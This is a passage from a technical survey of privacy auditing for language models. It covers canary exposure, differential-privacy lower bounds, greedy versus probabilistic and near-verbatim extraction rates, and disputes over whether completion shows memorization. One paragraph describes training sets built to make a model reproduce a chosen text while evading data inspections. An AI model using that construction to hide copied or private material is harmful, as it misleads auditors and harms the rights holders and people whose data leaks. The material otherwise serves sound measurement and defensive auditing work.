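ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR) = ln(0.5 / 2^−exposure) = ln 2 × (exposure − 1).

| Median exposure | FPR at which the attack finds half of the planted canaries | Smallest ε compatible with it |
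|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.4 |
| 6.6 | 1% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.2 |

The proof behind a private training procedure gives an upper bound on ε, and the canaries give a lower bound. Suppose a developer claims an ε of 4, but canaries planted once have a median exposure of 10. That exposure implies an ε of at least 6.2, so there is probably a mistake in the proof or the program. If each canary was planted eight times, the tester must divide the lower bound by eight, because the guarantee covers one record at a time. The bound is then 0.8, which is consistent with the claimed ε of 4.

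The rates also come from a limited number of canaries, so a valid audit has to allow for sampling error. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a method from Thomas Steinke and colleagues (2023) that needs only one training run. They generated 1,000 canaries, planted a random half of them, and guessed the membership of the 100 they were most confident about. If each canary has a 50% chance of being planted and the training procedure has privacy parameter ε, an attacker can guess a canary's membership correctly with a probability of at most *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε). This is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98% for an ε of 4. The audit can therefore rule out a value of ε if the attacker makes more correct guesses than that value would plausibly allow.

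For versions of GPT-2 trained with a claimed ε of 4, the best canaries gave a lower bound of about 1. If the privacy proof is right, the true leakage could be anywhere between the two. Panda and colleagues call this the first successful audit of language-model training in which the attacker sees only the final model's probabilities and can't train further models. It succeeded under favourable conditions, with each canary used about 100 times in training. When each was used only about once, the lower bound was zero.

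The number of guesses also limits this audit. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would give a lower bound of only 2.99 at 99% confidence, so the audit could never have contradicted the claim of 4, however badly the program protected the data. By the same reasoning, and ignoring δ, 500 correct guesses out of 500 would give a lower bound of about 4.7.

A low exposure is harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues trained their small model with several levels of protective noise, planting one canary each time. The estimated exposure was 31.0 without noise and between 1.1 and 3.2 with it, even at an ε of one billion, which guarantees nothing in practice. They took this as evidence that a little noise protects far better than the proof can guarantee. That may be true for this canary, but a model that had memorized nothing would reach an exposure of at least 3.2 about one time in nine, so the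 differences between the noise levels mean very little. The result also doesn't show that another canary would be equally safe.

### What random planting solves

Planted and unused canaries are drawn at random from the same distribution, so a blind baseline can't beat guessing except by luck.

The tester normally has to plant the canaries before training. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) proposes instead using the random strings in a fixed format that ordinary training data already contains, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. The tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and use them as non-members. The tester can then audit a finished model without retraining it, provided they know which strings were in its training data.

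A fair comparison between planted and unused canaries measures only how well the model remembers that kind of canary. Carlini and colleagues reported that their results depended on the set of possible secrets but hardly on the exact format. They advised testers to use very unusual canaries to approximate the worst case and more typical ones for the average case. In later experiments, the choice of canary mattered much more than those results suggest.

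### Canaries that are easier to detect

Developers of large models have planted canaries made of random tokens and reported little memorization, while outside researchers have extracted training text from deployed models. Panda and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the choice of text. Researchers who extract data look for whatever is easiest to extract, but random tokens aren't necessarily what a model memorizes best.

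They fine-tuned ten models with up to three billion parameters, training on each canary about once. Each canary was an ordinary passage followed by a single secret token, and they compared five ways of choosing that token. The first two columns of results below show the TPR at an FPR of 1% for two models fine-tuned on conversations in which people describe themselves. The last column shows the lower bound on ε, at 99% confidence, for GPT-2 fine-tuned on restaurant descriptions with a claimed ε of 4.

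| Secret token | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% | 44.2% | 0 |
| One of the rarest in the fine-tuning data | 15.0% | 49.6% | 0.20 |
| One that rarely follows the token before it | 19.2% | 52.4% | 0 |
| The one the model finds least likely | 7.2% | 39.2% | 0.54 |
| A new token, used only in the canaries | 49.6% | 28.2% | 1.01 |

Every row in the last column has the same claimed guarantee, model and data. An auditor using random canaries would have found no evidence of leakage, but one using new tokens would have found some.

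New tokens work well because a language model has separate weights for each token in its vocabulary. The model learns to predict a new token only from the planted canaries, so training on a canary leaves an unusually clear trace. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, new tokens did worse than random tokens, although a higher learning rate nearly doubled their TPR, to 54.6%. In these tests, the loss was computed on the secret token alone. When it was computed on the whole text, as in pre-training, the TPR of new tokens fell to 13.2% on the Qwen model and 0.8% on the Llama model.

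New tokens are a legitimate way to test differential privacy, because that guarantee has to hold for every possible record. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes a similar audit of Google's Gemma 2 with tokens that didn't occur in the fine-tuning data, and leaves the best design to future research. New tokens are much less convincing as a measure of risk to ordinary users, because a real phone number consists of digits that the model has seen many times.

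A very unusual canary can also be a poor test of leakage through synthetic text. Some organizations fine-tune a model on private data and release only synthetic text that the model generates. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) showed that attacks on such text can reveal which records the model trained on. The canaries that are easiest to detect in the model itself left little trace in its synthetic text, because a model writing ordinary emails or reviews rarely produces gibberish. The researchers therefore gave their canaries an ordinary beginning and an improbable ending. The beginning resembles what the model normally writes, so the ending has a better chance of influencing the output.

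In a Google study, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) sought a compromise between strange and natural canaries. They had a language model write texts like the private data, using a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. They tested these canaries by fine-tuning Gemma 3 on the Enron emails with a common method that trains only a small number of added weights. A model with so few trainable weights may be unable to learn a completely random string. The amount of randomness that maximized memorization rose with the number of trainable weights, and was lower for attacks that reconstruct the canary's text than for membership attacks. A canary that gives the worst case for one model and attack may therefore be too random, or not random enough, for another.

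To audit synthetic text, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tune a second model on it and test that model for the original canaries. This can detect a canary that slightly shifted the wording of thousands of synthetic texts without appearing in any of them.

### When the model can copy the secret

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on pairs of inputs and target answers, and computes the loss only on the answers. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026), an OpenAI study, tested how canaries behave in this kind of training. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify messages from bank customers. Each canary added an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code to the target answer. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others it had "[redacted]" in the code's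 place. The researchers then measured exposure by hiding the code from the input and ranking it against all 10,000 possibilities, so the maximum possible exposure was 13.3.

With the code visible during training, the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, close to the value for no memorization. With the code redacted, it reached its maximum by 16 appearances. The model was trained to write the code in both cases, but when the input contains the code, the model can copy it and gains little from linking it to the customer's name. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed this by putting a different code in the input at test time. The models trained with visible codes copied the new one every time.

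An auditor who left the secrets in the input during the test would have seen the model write every one correctly and might have reported severe memorization. With the secrets hidden, the same model shows almost no memorization. The researchers recommend testing three ways, with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with another secret in its place.

They also tried disguising the code in the inputs to a model that reads screenshots. These codes were longer, and the researchers ranked each one against 19,999 random alternatives, so the maximum exposure was 14.3. After four appearances, the median exposure was between 1.2 and 1.9 when the screenshot showed the code with blocks of characters reversed. It was 3.05 when each letter and digit was shifted four places along, and 8.76 when the researchers also reversed blocks of eight characters. It reached the maximum when the code was redacted.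 The code could be worked out from every disguised version, but the model seems to have relied more on memory when working it out was harder.

### Repetition, timing and other canaries

More appearances generally meant higher exposure. In an email-rewriting task, for example, the median for a small Qwen model was about 4 after eight appearances and reached the ceiling by sixteen. But the number of appearances didn't determine the result. In the banking task, each canary appeared eight times with its code redacted, and the median exposure depended on where in the training run those appearances fell:

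| Position of the eight appearances | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The likely reasons are the same two as in the OLMo 2 experiment. Texts seen late in training have less time to fade, but they change the weights less once the learning rate has fallen. Carlini and colleagues had recommended using canaries to compare two ways of training a model and choose the one that memorizes less, but the timing of the canaries can change the result. An auditor would conclude that the constant learning rate is safer after planting canaries only in the first fifth of training, but would conclude the opposite after planting them only in the last fifth. Spreading the canaries over the whole run avoids both mistakes, but the average can then hide a vulnerable period.

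Canaries also affect one another. In the banking task, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but their median rose to the ceiling when the run also included canaries that appeared more or less often. The two designs also differed in the total number of canary appearances. In the screenshot task, the researchers kept one group of canaries and their positions fixed while adding others that appeared eight or sixteen times. The original group's median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for canaries that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the ceiling for those that appeared twice.

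Schwarzschild and colleagues leave the cause open. The frequent canaries may teach the model a general habit of recalling a code from the surrounding details, which helps it recall the rare ones. Whatever the cause, a tester who plants hundreds of canaries to get a precise estimate may be changing the memorization they are trying to measure. A lower bound on ε stays valid, because differential privacy has to hold whatever else is in the training data. But treating the exposure of a canary planted once as the exposure of a real secret that appears once is risky, since the real data may contain nothing like the other canaries.

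### A low exposure and a high one

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model to turn doctors' notes into letters to patients. An auditor plants invented patients, each with a random four-digit code that appears in both the notes and the letter. After 16 appearances, the median exposure is 1.1, and the clinic concludes that the model doesn't memorize personal details. But in some of the real letters, a secretary has added a relative's phone number that isn't in the notes. The model can't copy that number from the notes, so it can predict it only by remembering it. If the clinic's model behaves like the one in the banking experiment, a canary with its code in the letter alone might have reached the maximum exposure. The clinic's low result would then be accurate for details in the notes but would seriously understate the risk of leaking the phone numbers.

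Now suppose that the auditor plants only codes that are missing from the notes, again 16 times each, and gets the maximum exposure of 13.3. This result shows that the model can retain an unpredictable detail that appears repeatedly in its training data, but not that it has memorized the typical patient letter. Most letters appear only once, and most of their sentences are easy to predict from the notes. A random four-digit code starts with a probability of about one in 10,000, so training can raise it a great deal. Training on a sentence such as "Please come back in six weeks" changes much less, because the sentence is already likely.

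Unusual canaries don't always overstate the risk to ordinary text, though. Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Regularization*, planted sequences of five random words in a collection of company emails. They then gave the trained model the first word of a sequence and checked whether it completed the rest. A model trained for less than one pass over the data completed very few of the random sequences, but more of the real ones from the emails. The researchers attribute this to the grammatical structure of the real sequences. The comparison doesn't establish that the model had memorized more of the real text, because a grammatical sequence is also easier to complete without having seen it. But an auditor who tested only the random words would have missed that the model could reproduce some sequences from the emails.

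## Extraction rates: how they are counted and what they miss

A canary test measures how well a model retains text that a tester planted. To measure how much of its ordinary training text a model can reproduce, testers give it the beginning of a real training sequence and check whether it writes the rest. The standard test has four steps:

1. Take a sequence of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix.
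3. Have the model write 50 more by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.
4. Count a success if these match the next 50 tokens of the training text, the suffix, exactly.

The extraction rate is the share of tested sequences that are successfully extracted. In the kind of test researchers call discoverable extraction, the tester needs the training text to write the prompts. An outside attacker usually doesn't have that text, so the test is closer to an audit than to a simulated attack.

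For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, researchers generated text from GPT-2 without prompting it with training text, and identified about 600 memorized passages by hand. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later put these passages at 0.00000015% of the training data. That figure seems too low, since even at 100 characters each, 600 passages would make up about 0.00015% of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text, but the share is tiny either way. The later paper prompted models with training text and estimated that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training data, the Pile. GPT-J is larger than GPT-2 and had different training data, but most of the gap must come from the change of method.

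Developers have since adopted the test. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) lists the release reports for Google's PaLM 2, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma models and for Meta's Llama 3 among the documents that use it. Readers can compare two extraction rates only if both teams tested in the same way, because the details of the test greatly affect the result.

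### The choices behind the rate

Running the test on the whole Pile would have taken Carlini, Lee and colleagues more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they used samples. They drew 50,000 sequences at random to estimate how much of the Pile a model had memorized. To study repetition, they built a second sample that gave rare and frequent sequences equal weight, with 1,000 sequences that occur six to eight times in the Pile, for example, and 1,000 that occur 724 to 861 times. A model with 1.3 billion parameters completed about 40% of this second sample. That rate doesn't apply to the whole Pile, because very little of the Pile occurs hundreds of times.

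A longer prefix makes extraction easier. On the repetition-weighted sample, the six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% after a prefix of 450. Some memorized passages therefore fail the standard test only because the prompt is short. *Shared Path* (2025) reports the same trend, with a few exceptions, for multilingual models given prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens. But an attacker who needs 450 exact tokens of a document to obtain the next 50 already has most of the text. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a longer prefix reveals more only if there is more memorization to uncover, so testers can't use one to make a model produce arbitrary text.

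Shortening the suffix raises the rate even more. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages with a prefix of 50 tokens. The model completed 0.74% of the passages when the suffix was 50 tokens long and 7.54% when it was 10. Part of the increase comes from short phrases that a model can guess without having memorized them. But a long suffix causes misses. If a model writes a person's phone number correctly and then gets the next sentence wrong, the standard test counts a failure. The developers of Pythia used a suffix of 32 tokens and *Shared Path* used 15, so their rates can't be compared directly with those from the standard test.

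Extraction rates also depend on the decoding method. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tried beam search, which tracks many possible continuations and chooses the most probable one at the end. With 100 continuations, it found slightly more memorized text than greedy decoding. For diffusion language models, the number of decoding steps matters as well. These models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, choosing the tokens within each step independently. Suppose that two blanks should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that fills both at once writes "New York" only a quarter of the time, because it may also write mixtures such as "New Angeles". If it fills one blank first and chooses the second based on the first, it writes "New York" half of the time.

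Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, prove that splitting the steps in which a model fills in text into smaller ones, without changing the order, can't lower the chance of exact recovery, provided that additional correct context never hurts. In one example, the open diffusion model LLaDA-8B recovered an email address from its training data with the maximum number of steps but not with a single step. A developer who tests with fewer steps than users can choose may therefore report too low an extraction rate.

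Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as a match. The standard test accepts only the suffix that follows the prefix in the chosen sequence. But the same prefix, such as the first lines of a software licence, may have several continuations in the training data, and the test doesn't count it when the model reproduces one of the others. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found considerably more memorization when they searched the whole training set for each output, but that search took too much computing to do routinely.

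### Probabilistic extraction

Most chatbots pick each token at random according to its probability, usually from among the most probable ones, instead of decoding greedily. The same prompt can give different answers, and a user can try again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with *q*, the probability that a single attempt produces the exact suffix. The tester can compute *q* without generating any text, by running the model once over the prefix and suffix and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens.

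The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To succeed at least once with probability *p*, an attacker therefore needs

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

attempts, rounded up.

Suppose a model gives 48 of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of almost 1 and the other two a probability of 0.1 each, with a different token more likely in both of those places. Then *q* is 0.01. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token at the first of the two places, so the standard test always scores the passage as zero. A user who samples has a 90% chance of getting the passage within 230 attempts (ln(0.1)/ln(0.99) ≈ 229.1).

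Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues found a training passage that Pythia 12B can reproduce under sampling but not under greedy decoding. Each of the first 36 suffix tokens was the model's most probable next token. The 37th was the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different token and diverged from the passage, although every later token would have been the most probable if decoding had stayed on the passage. When each token is sampled from the 40 most probable, the model generates the whole suffix in 16.2% of attempts.

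| Chance per attempt, *q* | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.162 (the Pythia passage) | 4 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.00001 | 69,315 | 230,258 |

Greedy decoding can also make a passage look easier to extract than it is. If each of the 50 tokens is the model's top choice with a probability of 0.9, the standard test counts the passage as extracted. But the probability *q* of sampling all 50 tokens is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a user who samples would need 446 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the passage at least once.

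Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues measured how much this changes the overall rate, using 10,000 sequences from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, sampling would extract 9.04% and 16.07%. These are theoretical maximums, because they include every sequence whose tokens are all among the model's 40 most probable choices at each step, however unlikely the whole sequence is. A more realistic figure for the smaller model is 4.4%, the share of sequences that an attacker would have a 90% chance of obtaining within 500,000 attempts. That is more than three times the greedy rate. Few of these sequences can be lucky guesses, since the corresponding figure for emails outside the training data was 0.3%.

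The greedy rate overstates extraction when someone makes only a few attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, it took about 17 attempts before the share of sequences with at least an even chance of appearing reached the greedy rate of 1.3%. Someone who prompts the model once or twice will therefore see less training text than a release report suggests.

The choice of test can even change which model appears to leak less. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data. But for any given number of attempts and chance of success, more sequences were extractable from GPT-Neo.

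The researchers deliberately don't recommend one number of attempts for every purpose. An attacker looking for a credit card number can check each candidate with a payment system, so succeeding on the 230th attempt is as useful as succeeding on the first. A company can make this harder by limiting how often a user can query the model. The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognize the right output. Someone with 230 versions of a medical history and no way to check them hasn't learned much, even if one is correct.

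### Near-verbatim extraction

Exact matching counts an extraction attempt as failed if the model changes a single comma. This makes sense for passwords, because an almost correct password doesn't work, but much less sense for copyright, because a copy can infringe without being identical, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out.

An output counts as near-verbatim extraction if it is within a set distance of the training text. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allow up to five such changes in a 50-token suffix.

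This is easy to check for greedy decoding, which produces only one output. For sampling, the tester has to add up the probabilities of all the acceptable outputs, and there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace two tokens out of 50. The tester could instead generate many outputs and count the acceptable ones, but a reliable estimate of a probability as low as 0.001 would take about 100,000 outputs for each sequence.

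Decoding-constrained beam search looks only at the continuations that the model is most likely to write:

1. Start from the prefix and consider each of the model's 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations so far, and extend each of them with its own 40 most probable next tokens.
3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, and keep all 800 candidates from the last step.
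4. Discard the candidates that differ from the training text by more than five changes, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other acceptable continuations. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs. It works well for memorized text because a continuation with a high total probability can contain only a few tokens that aren't the model's top choice. Each such token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them would bring the total below 0.001. A 50-token continuation that reaches 0.001 can therefore contain at most nine, so it usually stays among the 20 that the search keeps.

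For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of generating the exact suffix and at least a 71.6% chance of generating either the exact suffix or a near-verbatim version. It takes 15 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting the exact text, but only two if near-verbatim versions count.

Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors also compared the four ways of counting on OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data. For the probabilistic tests, they counted a sequence as extracted if the model had a probability of at least 0.001 of generating it. At a probability of 0.001, about 2,300 attempts give a 90% chance of generating the sequence at least once.

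| | Exact match | Up to five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small changes raised the probabilistic rate by about 80%. The most permissive test found about four times as many sequences as the standard one, although the model and the sequences were the same. The permissive tests didn't simply accept anything, because the rates on Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff stayed near zero. (The 0.61% is a little below the 0.74% that Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors measured with the same test on 5,000 other Wikipedia passages, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.)

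The gap was much larger for a famous book. Llama 2 70B had 4,324 extractable sequences from *The Great Gatsby*, and exact matching missed 1,606 of them. For 1,289 of those, the model had no chance of producing the exact text, because at least one token was outside its 40 most probable choices. Many of the differences were trivial. In one case, the model had a 77.7% chance of writing a version that differed only in the space after a dash. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained several editions of the book. The sequences overlap, so a single changed dash can affect several of them, and the counts don't represent separate passages.

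Exact matching missed only 76 sequences for the smallest Llama 2 model, which has seven billion parameters. Greedy decoding also missed more on larger models, both in this study and in the Pythia experiment. Developers who keep using the standard test as their models grow may underestimate the increase in extractable text.

A tolerance of five changed tokens is too loose for some leaks and too strict for others. Five tokens could cover a whole phone number, so an output could count as a success even though its only sensitive detail was wrong. A paraphrase or translation of a letter could reveal everything private in it but would not count, because nearly every token would differ.

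### Texts that an attack detects but the model doesn't reproduce

Extraction and membership inference can give opposite results for the same text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues calculated that, of the training members LiRA correctly flagged in their experiments, even the easiest to extract would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

The paper gives the negative log-probability of that text as approximately 5 but doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, *q* would be *e*⁻⁵, or 0.0067, and 341 attempts would be enough. With base 10, *q* is 0.00001 and the formula gives the paper's figure of 230,000 attempts, so the researchers must have used base 10 if both of the paper's figures are right.

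The paper also defines its score inconsistently, which could change the result. The main text describes it as the probability of 50 tokens after a prefix of 50, but the figure caption says it is the probability of the first 100 tokens. If the caption is correct, the score includes the probability of the prefix, which an attacker would supply in the prompt. The suffix alone would then be more probable than the score, and extracting it would take fewer attempts.

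Membership inference and extraction can give different results because a membership attack like LiRA measures how much training changed a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training. If training raises the probability of a passage from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, comparison with a good reference model can easily reveal the change, but no user will ever see the model generate the passage. In the OLMo 2 experiment described earlier, one exposure made each token of a document about 2.2% more probable on average. Over 50 tokens, this multiplies to a factor of about three, which makes no practical difference to the chance of extracting a passage that started at 10⁻⁴⁰.

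A membership attack can also miss text that is easy to extract. A passage whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.4 can be extracted in a few attempts, but the attack could miss such a small change. The model would probably have written this passage anyway, so extracting it is weak evidence of memorization. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues report no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction, but they compared only the texts that LiRA ranked highest. To learn how often a membership attack misses extractable text, they would have needed to start with the texts that are easiest to extract.

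### What an average over the training data hides

An extraction rate counts sequences regardless of which documents they come from. A model that reproduces 1% of the passages in 1,000 documents of equal length might be copying a little of every document or ten documents in full.

A random sample may also miss such documents altogether. If a model has memorized ten documents out of a million, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen documents has less than a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. The developer would most likely report a rate of zero, which differs from the true rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

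*TildeOpen LLM*, the report on an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, shows the problem in practice. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) used their own test instead of the standard one. They took 965 documents from the last part of the training data, gave the model the first half of each, and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the second half in words and short runs of characters. The average overlap was low in every language, and they concluded that the risk of verbatim reproduction was low.

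The highest scores flagged 51 documents that were not visible in the averages. Most were side-by-side translations, computer code or mathematics, where a high overlap is likely even without memorization. But one was a long set of medical instructions in Estonian that had appeared at least five times in the training data. For an English and a French document, the model had reproduced standard page elements word for word, though not the articles themselves.

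Even a check of the highest scores could miss some copying, because the test compares the whole second half of a document at once. If the model reproduced one paragraph of a long report but the rest of its output differed from the original, the overall overlap could stay low. The sample is also small for a model trained on two trillion tokens. If a tester found no copied documents among 965 chosen at random, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or thousands of documents in a collection of a few million. Testing more of the text that is repeated in the training data, as Carlini, Lee and colleagues did, would make copied documents easier to find, but the resulting rate would not describe the data as a whole.

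## When reproduced text is not evidence of memorization

A language model can reproduce training text without having memorized it. If a user pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and asks for it back word for word, the chatbot will usually repeat it, whether or not the paragraph was in its training data. An extraction rate, which measures how much training text a model reproduces, can include this kind of copying, even though people usually take each success as a sign of memorization.

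For *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 50-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 3,000 from articles dated after that data ended. The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the others. A tester who had tried only the training passages could have reported an extraction rate of 70%, although the model was just copying from the prompt.

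The problem is harder to spot when the prompt doesn't openly contain the text. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model write it. One text that met this test was hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". Cooper and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token line. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. That prompt contained several words of the remark, including "worst", "think" and "scenario".

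This was a single unseen remark, and Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the original definition of success. They required an average probability of 0.9 per token, so the whole remark could have a probability as low as 9%. Even so, the result shows that success on this test doesn't prove memorization. Schwarzschild's group had also run the search on unseen text and found no short prompts, but they used random strings and news sentences, which are less catchy than famous quotations, and tested them only on other models.

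Short matches can be mistaken for memorization even without a special prompt. Given 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article written after its training cutoff, OLMo 2 32B correctly predicted the next token 58% of the time, compared with 65% for articles in its training data. In a 2026 study of copyrighted books, Xinyue Liu and colleagues nevertheless counted every matching run of five or more words as extraction, while the usual 50-token suffix is about 37 words. Their prompts were detailed plot summaries, which can supply names and phrases from the passage. They discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but the model could still have assembled other short matches from the prompt's words. According to Cooper and colleagues, the study didn't include the same test on unseen books, so nobody knows how many of the matches would have occurred without memorization.

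### The case against extraction as evidence

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can reproduce text it hasn't memorized, even from an ordinary prompt. For example, a model that has learned to add can complete a sum it has never seen. Even if researchers limit the length of the prompt, or use only the words that come before the passage, they can't tell whether a correct completion came from memory or from general ability.

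They propose measuring memorization in bits, by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

memorized bits = log₂(*p*_target(*x*) / *p*_ref(*x*)),

or zero if the reference model gives the text a higher probability. In the earlier example of the spare key, training made the last four words of the teapot sentence 400 times as probable, so the model memorized 8.6 bits about them. The sentence about the mat gets zero bits, because the trained model found it slightly less probable than the reference model did.

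Morris and colleagues measured how much small models can store by training them on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and adding more strings to the training data didn't raise this amount. If this also holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store at most about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate that one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of data, so it couldn't have memorized most of it. The limit applies only to the total, though, and 3.6 gigabytes is enough for several thousand novels.

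Morris and colleagues then tested extraction on web text. They cut the text into 64-token sequences, removed duplicates, and trained models on collections of different sizes. With very little training data, the models completed 100% of the training sequences from the first 32 tokens. As the training data grew, the rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. They conclude that, once the training set is large enough, general knowledge accounts for all successful extraction.

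*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) challenges the use of completion as a test of what was in the training data. Liu and colleagues found sequences that a model completed word for word, removed every training sample containing them, and trained a new model from scratch. In many cases, the new model still completed the removed text.

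Some completions remained even after a much stricter filter based on shared runs of five tokens. Liu and colleagues' examples include the days of the week with their dates in December, the alphabet, and the first American presidents with their terms of office. In another example, the prompt repeats a heading several times and the model continues the repetition.

Liu and colleagues also built training sets that make a model complete a chosen text, even though no reasonable test for shared runs of words would find that text in the data. A developer could use such a set to teach a model a protected work and still pass an inspection that searches the data for the work's wording.

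### The reply about near-duplicates

Cooper and colleagues object that neither group removed near-duplicates of the training data from the texts they treated as unseen. Suppose a dataset contains fifty slightly different transcriptions of a speech, and a researcher removes one before training a model on the rest. If the model completes the removed version, it has probably memorized the speech from the other forty-nine, so the completion is evidence of memorization.

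*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment on OLMo 2 1B, gives an idea of how common such texts might be. The researchers gave the model the first 25 tokens of training documents and looked for documents where it correctly wrote the next 25. Many of the completed passages were software licences and other standard text, such as a header beginning "Copyright 2013 the original author or authors". The researchers then removed all exact copies of 1,000 completed passages from the training data. For a header like this one, that would leave versions with a different year or line break.

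Liu and colleagues themselves list near-duplicates among the causes of their results. They mainly criticize using word overlap to decide whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues also count close versions of a training text as members, so the two groups disagree less on this point than it appears from the reply.

Near-duplicates can't explain all the examples. A model can continue a list of weekdays and dates without having memorized any particular calendar, so that completion is a false positive, as Liu and colleagues' title implies. The deliberately constructed training sets raise a different problem, because a model that learned a letter from disguised fragments would still leak it, even if the data contained no close version. Liu and colleagues advise choosing a definition of membership that fits the consequences that matter, and the leak has the same consequences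 for the letter's writer whether or not the fragments were disguised.

The objection to Morris and colleagues is harder to assess. They describe their duplicate removal as perfect, but it was meant to catch sequences that become duplicates when cut to 64 tokens, so sequences that differ by a word or two may have remained. Splitting a collection at random puts near-copies in both the training set and the unseen set. A model that had memorized the shared wording would complete training and unseen sequences equally often, which is what Morris and colleagues observed. Searching the training data for near-copies of the unseen sequences that the models completed could settle this. Cooper and colleagues don't report such a search or estimate how much of the result near-copies explain.

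Even without near-copies, the result supports a narrower conclusion than "all". If the models completed 1% of the unseen sequences, for example, a sample of 10,000 would leave a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a model could memorize one training sequence in a thousand without a visible difference. The experiment also deliberately excluded repeated text, which models memorize most readily. The experiment shows that a nonzero extraction rate can occur without memorization, but not that this explains the rates developers report for models trained on the ordinary web.

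### The matched comparison

Both sides agree that reproducing a training text isn't enough by itself. Morris and colleagues compared the extraction rate on training text with the rate on unseen text, and earlier researchers had often run similar checks informally. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule for deciding about each passage:

1. Choose the passages to test, the candidates.
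2. Collect unseen passages, the controls, by the same rule. They should have the same source, format and length, and anything else that could affect their scores should match too.
3. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, with the same model, kind of prompt and decoding method. The score can be the probability that the model writes the passage exactly.
4. Choose an acceptable FPR and use the controls' scores to set a threshold.
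5. Claim memorization only for candidates that score above the threshold.

The threshold comes from a conformal *p*-value, which depends only on how a candidate ranks among the controls. With *N* controls, the value for a candidate *s* is

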